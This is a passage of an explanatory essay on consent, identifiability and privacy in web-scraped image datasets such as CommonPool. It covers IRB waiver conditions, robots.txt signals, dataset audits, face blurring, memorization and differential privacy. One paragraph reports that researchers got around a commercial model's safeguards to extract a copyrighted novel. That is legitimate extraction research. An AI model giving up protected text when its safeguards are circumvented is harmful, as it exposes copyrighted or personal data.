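Broad consent deals with some of the uncertainty about future uses. A researcher can ask once for permission to store identifiable information and use it in later studies, whether it was collected for earlier research or for another purpose, such as medical treatment. The request must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also say what information is involved, whether researchers will share it and with what kinds of institutions, and how long they will keep and use it, even if that is indefinitely. Unless people will be told about each study, the researcher must warn them that they won't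 be, and that they might have refused some of the studies. The Havasupai case shows why that warning matters. Members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists then used it for other purposes.

A photo site could in principle ask its users for broad consent, for example to let universities and companies use pictures of them to train software that recognises objects. A request for consent to any training by anyone would probably be too vague. Users could also consent only for themselves, not for friends who appear in the same pictures.

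If someone refuses broad consent, a board may not later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's information. This protects people who were asked well, but it also gives researchers a reason not to ask, because the board may still waive consent for people who never had the chance to refuse.

### The five conditions for a waiver

Most scraped pictures would never get as far as a waiver, because they are not private or because the exemption for public data covers them. For a dataset that did, section 46.116(f) requires the board to find and document all of the following:

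1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it without having that information in identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

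SACHRP thought that AI research, even where it needed full oversight, was "very likely" to qualify because researchers could not practicably do it otherwise. Boards would probably agree, but it is less clear that a dataset of photographs meets all five conditions.

SACHRP expected boards to find the risk minimal because the collection and use of data has become part of everyday life. That is reasonable for a street scene with a few distant pedestrians, but as a general rule it would make each new dataset easier to classify as minimal risk as companies scraped more. It also doesn't cover the passports that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool, since having strangers download their passports is not part of most people's everyday life.

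**Practicability.** Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's blurring missed human faces in at least 100 million images. Looking at each image for one minute would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, roughly 830 years, and would not identify or contact anyone. To find out whom to ask, the curators would have to run strangers' faces through a search engine, which is one of the things critics of these datasets fear. The Common Rule allows a board to let researchers consult records without consent in order to recruit people, but a board might well decide that identifying people through face searches would be worse than not asking them.

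The curators chose the size of the dataset, however. They released CommonPool in four sizes, the smallest with 12.8 million pairs. In a random sample that Hong and colleagues examined, the curators' face detector marked faces in about a quarter of the images, though some of these detections were wrong. At that rate, the smallest pool has around 3.2 million images marked as containing faces, and reviewing them would take about 27 work-years. A large company could afford that, but finding and contacting the people would be much harder.

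If a board waived consent because of size alone, curators could qualify by making their datasets bigger. The board would do better to ask how many pictures of people the research needs. Gadre and colleagues got their best results by keeping 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs and discarding the rest as less useful for training. That is still far too many to seek consent for one by one, but it shows that a curator can discard most of a scrape and get a better model.

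CommonPool would have most trouble meeting the condition on identifiable form, because its curators, Gadre and colleagues, tested what happens when faces are blurred. They filtered the data in two ways and, for each version, trained one model with faces left clear and one with faces blurred. They then tested the models on ImageNet, which involves sorting photographs into categories. With blurring, accuracy fell from 20.9 to 19.6 percent under one filter and from 28.7 to 28.2 percent under the other. The average over all the tests fell by 0.3 percentage points in both cases. They concluded that blurring made little difference.

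These were weak models, since the best one trained on CommonPool scored 79.2 percent on ImageNet. But *Privacy Blur* (2025) reports a similar result at a much larger scale. Researchers trained MetaCLIP, a model of the same general type, from scratch on 2.1 billion images with faces obscured in several ways, and the loss of accuracy on four classification tests was negligible. An earlier paper, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), reported a loss of less than 1 percent from blurring or covering faces.

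These results are less surprising than they look because of the tests used. Most measure how well a model recognises objects and animals, and one of the four in *Privacy Blur* uses traffic signs. The losses were more noticeable in segmentation, which means labelling each part of an image, and in estimating the position of people's bodies. Gadre and colleagues also warned that blurring could do more damage to generative models, especially those that need to produce faces.

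A board should therefore ask what the model is for. If it is meant to recognise objects, the curators can blur the faces and have no case for a waiver that covers clear ones. Someone building a model to generate realistic portraits has a better claim to need clear faces, but also more reason to ask the people pictured, because the model learns to make portraits from their faces.

Blurring does not make everyone anonymous. Captions can still name people, and Gadre and colleagues note that distinctive clothing can identify an athlete or a celebrity. If a curator removed everything that could identify the people in the images, those people would no longer count as human subjects, and nobody would need a waiver for the finished dataset. The curator would need one only for the time between downloading the images and obscuring them. A board could grant it on condition that the curator deleted the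 originals.

CommonPool could not currently meet such a condition, because its links lead to the original pictures. Hong and colleagues also point out that anyone can use the face coordinates in its table to extract the faces.

**Rights and welfare.** A waiver of consent always takes away the chance to refuse, so the drafters cannot have counted that loss alone as an adverse effect. But people may have other rights in their data. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, and gives people rights to see it, have it deleted and object to its use. The Common Rule leaves foreign and state law in place, so a board's waiver would not cancel these rights. The board could reasonably ask the curators how a person who had never heard of the dataset would exercise these rights.

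**Information afterwards.** Curators cannot write to people they cannot identify, but they can publish a notice and a way to search the dataset. LAION-5B offered a search tool. Hong and colleagues found that the tool's website was no longer accessible by 2025, although anyone with the skill could still run the code. The rule requires information afterwards only "whenever appropriate", so the board would decide whether a notice and a search tool are enough.

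### A licence from somebody else

Some curators point to a Creative Commons licence instead. Prabhu and Birhane rejected this because the licence settles copyright, not consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at Sony AI that required both permissions. People who submitted pictures of themselves had to consent to the use of their personal data and separately confirm that they had the right to license the images, since somebody else might own the copyright.

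The photographer could license the graduation photograph to the company, and the company could license it to everyone else, without anyone speaking to the woman in it. Even if she had uploaded it herself under an open licence, she might have been thinking of someone using it to illustrate a blog.

### Signals from websites

Other substitutes for consent are instructions to the people and programs that collect data. Site owners, photographers and developers can object in several ways, but the woman at her graduation can use almost none of them.

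| Signal | Who sets it | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers | Whoever runs the site | Ask the site to change it |
| Terms of service | The company behind the site | Ask the company to change them |
| Tag on a single image | Whoever controls the server or page | Ask them to add one |
| Copyright notice or watermark | Usually the photographer or publisher | Nothing |
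| Opt-out registry | Anyone who finds the item and objects | Object, if she finds out about the picture |
| "Am I in The Stack" | The holder of an account on a code-sharing site | Nothing, because it covers code |

A site owner uses robots.txt to list crawlers by name and state which parts of the site each may visit. The convention dates from the 1990s, when the main concerns were search engines and overloaded servers. Compliance is voluntary in most places, although a German court has treated such instructions as enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research.

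In CommonPool's datasheet, Gadre and colleagues answered a question about consent by saying that they respected robots.txt. This is true of only part of the process. Common Crawl obeys the file when it copies web pages, but the images on a page are often stored on a different server. Hong and colleagues found that the program that downloads CommonPool's images does not check the site's robots.txt. One of the program's developers told users that checking it was impractical.

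By default, the program obeys a tag that a server can attach to an individual image, so a site owner who has already banned crawlers in robots.txt must also tag every picture. The program requests the whole image before it reads the tag, so the site still pays for the traffic. When Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest pool in April 2025, 2.7 million images failed to arrive, about 51,000 of them because of these tags. Servers refused permission in 19 percent of the failures. The captions and links of the missing pictures remained in the table.

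Timing is also a problem, because site owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers only in 2023, after Common Crawl had taken the snapshots behind CommonPool. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) of the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from, measured how quickly the blocking spread. They studied 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, combining the biggest sources with a random sample of 10,000. For each domain, they collected old copies of robots.txt and the terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024.

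The study measured its results in tokens, the words and word fragments that developers use to count text. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains that completely barred at least one of the AI developers or web archives tracked. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. Terms of service covered more of the text, placing some restriction on roughly half of all tokens.

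Longpre and colleagues also found that site owners often failed to express their preferences accurately, largely because the system makes it difficult. An owner who objects to AI training has to know the name of every company's crawler. In the largest C4 sources, OpenAI's crawlers were barred from 25.9 percent of tokens and Meta's from only 4.1 percent, a difference that probably reflects how well known the crawlers were more than a preference for Meta. About 4.5 percent of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own but left its real crawler unblocked. Other sites banned crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues did not treat the absence of a restriction as consent.

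Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool in a similar way in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*. They took its two smaller pools and kept the pairs with English captions, which left 47.7 million downloadable images in the larger pool. They searched the captions, the text inside the pictures and the camera data stored in the image files for copyright notices. They found notices for 1.22 million of those images, about 2.6 percent, which suggests around 122 million in the full pool. Nearly all the notices were in the camera data, where someone looking at the picture would not see them.

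Watermarks were more common. Lee and colleagues found them on 106 of the 955 images they checked by hand, and from this they estimate a rate of 9 to 13 percent. A watermark detector that scored 96.7 out of 100 on a standard test scored 46.8 on CommonPool's images, on a measure that combines missed watermarks and false alarms. A curator who used it to remove watermarked images would therefore miss many and discard many others by mistake.

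They then read the terms of service for the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45 percent of the total. About 60 percent of the images from these domains came from sites that prohibited scraping, mostly in general terms that did not mention AI. A third came under terms that limited use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. Many of the domains belonged to hosting companies and delivery networks, whose terms reveal little about the site where a picture appeared. CommonPool lists the address of each image but not of the page it appeared on, so nobody can easily check that site's terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators publish the page address as well.

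A refusal in robots.txt can easily miss the people it is meant to stop. Robots.txt files completely barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, from about 48 percent of the pictures for which the researchers could retrieve a file. Where a file had a rule for crawlers in general, that rule barred them completely from only 3.9 percent of pictures. Someone who downloads CommonPool to train a model does not identify themselves as GPTBot, so most of these bans do not stop them.

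*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) lists several attempts at a better consent signal, including a file called ai.txt and a "noai" tag that the art site DeviantArt introduced for its members. None had been widely adopted at the time. Most offer only a yes or a no, so an artist cannot agree to non-commercial research and refuse everything else.

Opt-out registries depend less on site owners. The company Spawning runs a Do Not Train registry, and Hugging Face has connected its platform to a Spawning tool for finding and removing items. But as Hong and colleagues argue, people must first suspect they are in a dataset and then find their own data in it. They would have to repeat this for every dataset whose curators did not use the same registry. Lee and colleagues prefer opt-in consent for this reason.

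The lookup tool "Am I in The Stack" works better because the data it searches are linked to usernames. BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built a dataset called The Stack from openly licensed code on GitHub. Programmers can enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects are included and ask for removal from future versions. People in photographs have no equivalent of a username. Even code can involve people other than the account holder, since a file can contain a colleague's email address or a customer's details.

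A board can still use these signals if it treats refusals differently from silence. If a site owner has barred scraping, the board can tell the curators to leave the site out, much as the Common Rule stops a board from overriding a person's refusal of broad consent. The owner may only be protecting the business, but the people pictured lose nothing when the site is left out. The board cannot infer what those people want from an owner's silence.

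### What it takes to ask everyone

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) shows what a curator can build by asking people for consent first. Sony AI released it in 2025 for testing whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Xiang and colleagues, who created FHIBE, examined 27 comparable datasets and found mention of consent from the people shown for only four. For one of those four, Dollar Street, the consent request did not give AI development as the purpose.

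Sony considered ten data suppliers, tried out six and hired four. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be adults and pass a short test of English, the language of the project's materials. They signed a consent form that warned them of a low risk of identification. Sony discarded pictures for which it could not verify consent. The team used an image generator to paint over strangers in the background, then checked every picture by hand.

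The people pictured received a median of 12 times the local minimum wage for their estimated time. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. A research board might ask whether the pay was high enough to sway people's judgement, since more than 70 percent of the images come from lower-middle-income countries. The risks are modest and the right to withdraw is generous, so this pay is probably easier to defend than paying people nothing, as happens with scraped pictures.

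Hutiri and Hoag list residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington among those who could not take part in this project, possibly because several of these states have strict laws on biometric data. Asking for consent makes a curator deal with legal questions that can be postponed when scraping.

Quality control took more effort than the team expected. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, Xiang recalls that what they wanted "turned out to be far above the industry standard". They hired specialists to inspect each batch after the suppliers had checked it. A news summary from AllMind puts the initial cost of collection at more than $750,000, or about $73 an image, but this figure is unconfirmed. At that price, 100 million images would cost over $7 billion, although a larger project would probably pay less per image.

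FHIBE's terms also forbid using it to train models, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. The project shows that curators can obtain proper consent for a test set of about ten thousand images, the size of many datasets, but it doesn't show that anyone could build CommonPool this way. A developer might scrape pictures without people and pay for the ones with people, but would still need far more than 1,981 participants.

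### Lessons from emergency medicine

American rules already allow some research on people who cannot be asked for consent. When someone arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash, there may be no time to find a relative before treatment has to start. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule, 21 CFR 50.24, that allows trials of emergency treatments without consent in such cases.

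The exception applies only if patients are in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, the treatment must be needed before a representative can feasibly consent, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Taking part must offer them the prospect of direct benefit. The trial must also be impracticable without the exception, and a doctor who is not involved in the trial must agree with the board's findings.

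The rule adds protections to make up for the missing consent. Before the trial, the researchers or the board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. The researchers must publicly disclose their plans, with the risks and expected benefits, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must try to reach a representative or relative in the time available. They must also tell the patient or family about the trial at the earliest feasible opportunity and explain that the patient can stop taking part. Some trials have offered local residents a bracelet to wear if they want to be left out.

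Like these patients, people in scraped datasets cannot be identified in advance. But they are awake and could answer if someone found them, and their lives are not in danger. An unconscious patient may survive because of the trial, while people in a dataset get no direct benefit from it. The woman at her graduation, for example, gains nothing in particular from a better image classifier. Curators therefore cannot use the rule's justification for proceeding without consent.

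They could add its protections to the ordinary conditions for a waiver. Public disclosure would be the easiest. Before downloading anything, curators could publish the sites they planned to scrape, the intended uses and the start date, and give people time to object. This would work better than an opt-out registry that people discover after release, although most of those affected would still never see the notice.

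Consultation is harder for a web scrape than for a hospital, which serves a particular area. But the 50 domains that Lee and colleagues studied supply about 45 percent of the English-captioned images, or about a quarter without the delivery networks and hosting companies. Curators could talk to users of the largest photo-sharing sites, and to smaller groups with more at stake, such as patients on a health forum or parents who post pictures of their children. These people could not consent for anyone else, but they could tell a board which uses they would find acceptable and which sites the curators should exclude.

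Researchers in an emergency trial can tell local people what the treatment is and what its known dangers are. CommonPool's curators could have explained their methods, but they had looked at only a tiny fraction of the pictures. They would have had to find out what was in the dataset before they could disclose its risks to the public.

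## Finding personal information in a dataset too large to read

Researchers normally submit a written plan to show an IRB that a study has adequate provisions for privacy and confidentiality. The psychologist running the sleep study would explain that she stores her volunteers' names apart from their test results, links the two with a code, and lets only her assistants see the key. The board can judge this quickly because she knows what her files contain. CommonPool's curators could also have written a plan, but it would have covered 12.8 billion pairs, almost none of which anyone had looked at.

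The Common Rule gives little detail about what is adequate. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, a practical guide to the 2017 revision, suggests factors a board might consider, including whether someone could re-identify people after researchers remove their names, how widely the researchers will share the information, how long they will keep it, how they will secure it, and how much harm a leak would do. CommonPool's curators could have answered the questions about sharing and storage at once, since they meant to give the table to anyone who wanted it, but they could not have estimated the harm without knowing what was in the pictures.

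Boards have had little help with these judgements. HHS, the federal health department, wrote in a table of proposed changes to the rule that IRBs "were not designed to evaluate risks to privacy and confidentiality" and often knew little about them. It proposed uniform security standards so that boards would not have to assess each study's arrangements. But the campaign group EPIC reported in *Federal Agencies Issue New Common Rule Regs, Delay Privacy Safeguards* (2017) that the final rule deferred new safeguards and privacy guidance for boards, on the grounds that existing privacy laws were adequate.

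### Who counts as identifiable

Information is identifiable if the investigator can "readily" ascertain whose it is. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) points out that the rule doesn't define "readily" and each IRB interprets it for itself. Federal guidance deals mainly with codes. If researchers replace names with numbers and cannot get the key, the data are not identifiable. Boards look for details that would quickly reveal who someone is, such as a name or home address, according to *Our Theater of Anonymity* (Meeder and Doerr, 2025).

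Removing those details is less effective when someone can combine sources. A résumé with the name blacked out still shows a job title, a city, a university and a graduation year, and a networking site may list only one person who fits. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset, as Evans recounts in *Anonymous Until It Isn't*. The figure comes from a statistical model, not from a count of people who were re-identified. SACHRP thought that combining datasets made it very difficult to keep the implicit promise to research subjects that nobody would later link the data to them. Meeder and Doerr consider the standard increasingly meaningless.

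The definition also refers only to what "the investigator" can find out. IAPP's *In these changing times, anonymization cannot keep up with AI*, an opinion article from an association of privacy professionals, argues that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them, what other data the holder has and what the holder can do with both. CommonPool's curators had no interest in naming anyone. A stalker who downloads the same picture and pays for a face search engine might identify the person in it, but the definition does not take this into account because he is not the investigator.

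An MRI scan of the head records enough of the face for a computer to reconstruct it, and brain researchers have measured how often face recognition software can match the reconstruction to a photograph. Jwa and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Microsoft's software compared photographs of 84 volunteers with faces reconstructed from their scans. It ranked the right scan first for 70 of them, or 83 percent. In a 2021 study with newer software and 157 volunteers, the rate was 97 percent. Removing the face, as researchers usually do before sharing a scan, cut the rate to 10 percent or less, but filling the gap with an average face raised it to between 28 and 38 percent, depending on the removal tool. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) reports a later test on 182 people, in which free software was right in up to 59 percent of cases and commercial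 systems in 92 to 98 percent.

In these tests, the software only had to choose from a small pool of people, and the right person was always in it. Jwa and colleagues used artificial data to simulate larger pools, adding enough random noise to match the 2021 results for a pool of 157. With 865,000 candidates, roughly the number of people aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area, accuracy fell from 37.6 to 0.6 percent for the filled-in scans and from 9.6 to 0.03 percent for scans with the face simply removed. They concluded that such scans were still not readily identifiable, and warned that restricting access to them would greatly hinder science while doing very little to protect privacy.

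That conclusion is fair for scans without faces, but we can infer little from it about the clear photographs in CommonPool, which are the kind of picture face search engines are made for. Other information also made matching easier in the simulation. If the searcher knew that the person in a filled-in scan was a Black woman aged 25 to 29, the pool shrank from 865,000 to about 6,500 and accuracy rose from 0.6 to 8.6 percent. A caption or web address can narrow the search in the same way, and a caption that includes a name may identify the person without a search.

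### The overdue re-examination

The drafters of the 2017 revision expected technology to change what "readily" meant, so they required the regular re-examination that SACHRP called overdue in 2022. On the same schedule, 45 CFR 46.102(e)(7) requires agencies to assess which techniques can generate identifiable private information and to publish a list of them in the Federal Register after public comment. A list that included face search would help a board reviewing photographs.

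The agencies appear to have done neither. Even counting from January 2019, when institutions had to start following the revised rule, the first round was due by January 2020 and the second by January 2024. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the duty and the criticism that AI was making re-identification easier, but mentioned no completed review and no list.

The office that would normally lead this work has since lost much of its staff. Molly Klote, director of the Office for Human Research Protections, was dismissed in July 2025 after six months in the job. She told Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, that HHS had still been writing its plan for implementing the revised rule, though every other federal agency already had one. HHS is now working on further changes. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed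 Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, quotes an official notice of a planned rule that would reduce the burden on researchers and boards. The quoted passages do not mention identifiability.

### What the auditors found in CommonPool

To find out whether a dataset contains identifiable people, a board would need a dataset audit, a systematic examination of its contents. Hong and colleagues audited the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of one-thousandth of the full dataset. About 10 million of the sample's images were still available.

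Nobody could read that many either, so the team used software to decide what to look at. One program extracted the text inside the images, and another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched this text and the captions for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of its detections were wrong, and it sometimes flagged random strings of digits as bank account numbers. The researchers therefore checked flagged items themselves and counted only those they could confirm. They searched mainly in English and describe their results as a lower bound.

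In CommonPool, the researchers found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. They give no total. Many of the documents were on image-hosting sites, where it was hard to tell whether the owner had posted them or someone had stolen them. The researchers traced one social security number to a military document uploaded by a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so it would have remained online even if the owner had deleted the original post.

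To find résumés, the team searched the text of the images for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could be downloaded. After removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents, the team had 805 left. They then looked for each person online and accepted a profile or news item only if it matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. This confirmed 168 résumés. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 in the full dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of this range.

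Most of the 168 résumés included contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Some gave the writer's religion, disability or criminal record, and a few included government identification numbers. People looking for work may well have wanted strangers to see their résumés, but they had also included their referees' telephone numbers and their children's birth dates. Twenty of the résumés appeared more than once on image-hosting sites.

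The team confirmed 142 items that gave a person's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of the people were celebrities, and others had given interviews to newspapers. Faces appeared in 139 of the images, but CommonPool's face detector had marked a face in only 119 of them.

**Children.** Keyword searches found a child's passport and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures tended to come from news articles and blogs, whose authors may have had the parents' permission to publish them. Searching by type of website worked badly. The researchers found about 12,700 images from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classed as safe for children, but those they examined mainly showed toys and cartoons. They also checked all 315 images from sites certified under a US children's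 privacy scheme, and found children's faces in 14 and names in 14. A board that looked for children's data only on children's websites would miss most of the worst cases.

**Locations.** Cameras can store the time, place and owner's name inside an image file, often without the owner realising. CommonPool's download program extracts and saves this information. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and when the team re-examined 5,000 of them, 28.6 percent gave a precise latitude and longitude. That suggests about 29 million such images in the full dataset. Around 6 percent of the precisely located images also had someone's full name in the file, often the photographer's or camera owner's. If the picture was taken at home, the file could reveal a name and address, even if nobody is in the picture.

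### Counting the faces that the blurring missed

Hong and colleagues tested the blurring on 100,000 randomly chosen items. They compared the results of Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face detector, with those of SCRFD, the free program that CommonPool's curators had used. In 1,445 images, Rekognition detected at least one face and SCRFD detected none. The researchers looked at all of these images and found human faces in 854. Another 357 were drawings or cartoons, and 234 had no face.

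The estimate for the full dataset is simple:

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

The team gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 119 million, slightly wider than usual because they made several estimates and each could be wrong by chance. The true number is probably higher, because they didn't look for faces that both programs missed or count images in which SCRFD found one face but missed another. Rekognition detected more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images altogether, so more than 1,500 of those were outside the count. But about a fifth of the links no longer worked by April 2025, so someone downloading the dataset then would have received fewer of these images.

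Most of the missed faces were tiny, under 400 pixels in area, or about 20 by 20. A face that small is hard to recognise on its own, but the researchers also found many clear ones. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a child who was unmistakably under 13. At those rates, the full dataset would have roughly 6.7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, and about 6 million with the unblurred face of a young child. These figures are much less certain than the total because each is based on about fifty images.

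The curators had evidence from their own tests that SCRFD would miss faces. It found 90.5 percent of them, while Rekognition found 93.8 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest the curators may have chosen SCRFD because it was fast and free. At a 90.5 percent detection rate, SCRFD would leave about 95 million faces visible in a dataset with a billion faces.

The faces SCRFD missed were also younger on average than those it found, according to Rekognition's age estimates, and the images were darker. Neither estimated age nor image darkness is a reliable measure of who the people were, but the errors may affect some groups more than others. Blurring faces also doesn't remove everything a model can learn about a person, since models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could still predict people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators suspected that the models were using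 other parts of the image, or faces the detector had missed.

### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling works for faces because they are common, but it is much less useful for rare items such as passports. Suppose a curator carefully checks 100,000 random items and finds no passports. If passports made up a proportion *p* of the dataset, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^100,000, which stays above 5 percent as long as *p* is below about 3 in 100,000. The curator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the full dataset contains no more than about 384,000 passports. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the proportion is about three divided by the sample size.

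The table shows what a search that found no personal information would prove about 12.8 billion items, and how long one person working 2,000 hours a year would take to look at each item for a minute.

| Items checked, none found | Number that could still be in the dataset | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,293, as many as the curators checked for faces | 11.7 million | 55 hours |
| 100,000 | 384,000 | 10 months |
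| 1 million | 38,400 | 8 years |
| 12.8 million, the whole of the smallest version | 3,000 | 107 years |

This assumes that the person checking never makes a mistake. The sample must also be random, which rules out looking through the first few thousand rows or the most popular websites.

For some material, even 3,000 items would be far too many. In 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B by searching for them specifically. If a dataset of CommonPool's size had a thousand such images, a random sample of 100,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Curators have to search for rare and serious content directly, for example by comparing image fingerprints with lists of known illegal pictures, or by looking for the words that appear on passports.

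Nobody knows what a targeted search has missed. Hong and colleagues' résumé search relied on English terms in the text of the image, and a search of the captions found around 14,000 further candidates, too many for the team to check. Curators can estimate how much a search misses by hiding a few hundred known documents in the data and counting how many it finds. If it finds 80 percent of them, they can adjust their total to account for the missing 20 percent, but the estimate covers only the kinds of document they thought to hide.

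### From the dataset into a model

Anyone who downloads the dataset can see the pictures in it, but most people affected by a dataset will encounter it only through models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in response to each batch of examples, and doesn't normally store a copy of the data. Sometimes, though, the parameters retain an example so closely that the model can reproduce it, which is called memorization. Experts convened for GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) listed the exposure of sensitive information in raw datasets among AI's privacy risks.

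Researchers test for memorization by trying to extract training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized. They confirmed that 604 were in the training data word for word, and some of these contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Researchers later extracted personal information from ChatGPT.

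Image generators can do the same. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, which came from LAION-5B, and generated 500 images from each caption. They identified 109 near-copies of training images, more than half of which were photographs of a recognisable person. Only a tiny proportion of the captions produced a near-copy, but the people pictured had no say in whether their photographs were reproduced. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which further training made image generators reproduce more of their original data, even when the attacker did not have the captions.

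Duplicates raise the risk that a model will reproduce personal information from its training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model generated a passage that appeared ten times in its training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Because CommonPool's curators did not compare the images with each other, a résumé posted on several hosting sites would stay in the dataset several times. Removing duplicate images would reduce this risk without anyone having to decide which images are private.

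CLIP, the kind of model that CommonPool was made for, can reveal who was in its training data even though it doesn't generate pictures. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), by Dominik Hintersdorf and colleagues, describes a test that needs only some photographs of a person and a list of possible names. If the model consistently matches the photographs with the right name, its training data probably included that person's name and face together.

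Recent measurements show that newer, better models still memorize training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems. They recovered about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from xAI's Grok 3 by asking the models to continue the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of it, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 percent.

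A famous novel is an extreme case because many copies of it are online, which isn't true of most people's résumés. A 2025 study of open models by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest had not memorized most of the books tested. But the results for Claude and GPT-4.1 show why a board should be careful with extraction tests. A test can prove that a model memorized a text, but it can't rule that out, because the model may be refusing to repeat the text or a better attack might work.

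Filtering personal information out of the training data helps the people whose details the filter finds. But Hong and colleagues cite evidence that removing some personal information can make a model more likely to memorize what is left. If so, a board can't assume that removing 90 percent of the telephone numbers also removes 90 percent of the risk.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

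Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) controls how different the two probabilities can be. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and developers normally make it far smaller than one divided by the number of records. If both are zero, the model learns nothing from the record.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain résumé was in the training data. If ε is 2, and ignoring δ, training is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce any given model with the résumé as without it. Studying the model could then raise that person's estimate to about 7 percent at most. If ε is 8, the estimate could rise to about 97 percent, which is hardly any protection. A curator or developer who says only that a model is "differentially private" has therefore left out the most important detail,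 the value of ε.

Developers usually do this by limiting how much each example can change the model at each step and then adding random noise. The noise hides the effect of individual examples but also makes it harder for the model to learn, so developers need much more computing power to make up for it.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained from scratch in this way. Its ε was at most 2 and its δ about one in ten billion. Google gave the model passages of 50 tokens from its training data and found no sign that it had memorized what came next. The guarantee considerably reduced the model's performance, which Google compared to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored about 11 percent, against about 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size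 trained without the guarantee.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If someone's résumé appears in three sequences, the effective ε for that person can be as high as 6, and the limit on the ratio rises from about 7 to about 400. Google acknowledged that the model can learn a fact that appears in many sequences. This makes the model useful, but it also means the model could learn someone's home address if it appears on twenty websites. Curators cannot easily offer a guarantee for each person unless they can tell which records concern the same person.

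Differential privacy would also do nothing for people whose pictures are in a public dataset, because it limits only what the model reveals. SACHRP noted that such techniques were complex, poorly understood and often made the data less useful, and thought researchers were unlikely to adopt them unless regulators required it. Meeder and Doerr are more sceptical of the whole effort, describing a privacy "arms race" that researchers can't win. They point out that some patients with rare diseases would accept a loss of privacy in return for progress. Unlike those patients, people in a web-scraped dataset usually can't be asked whether they would accept this.

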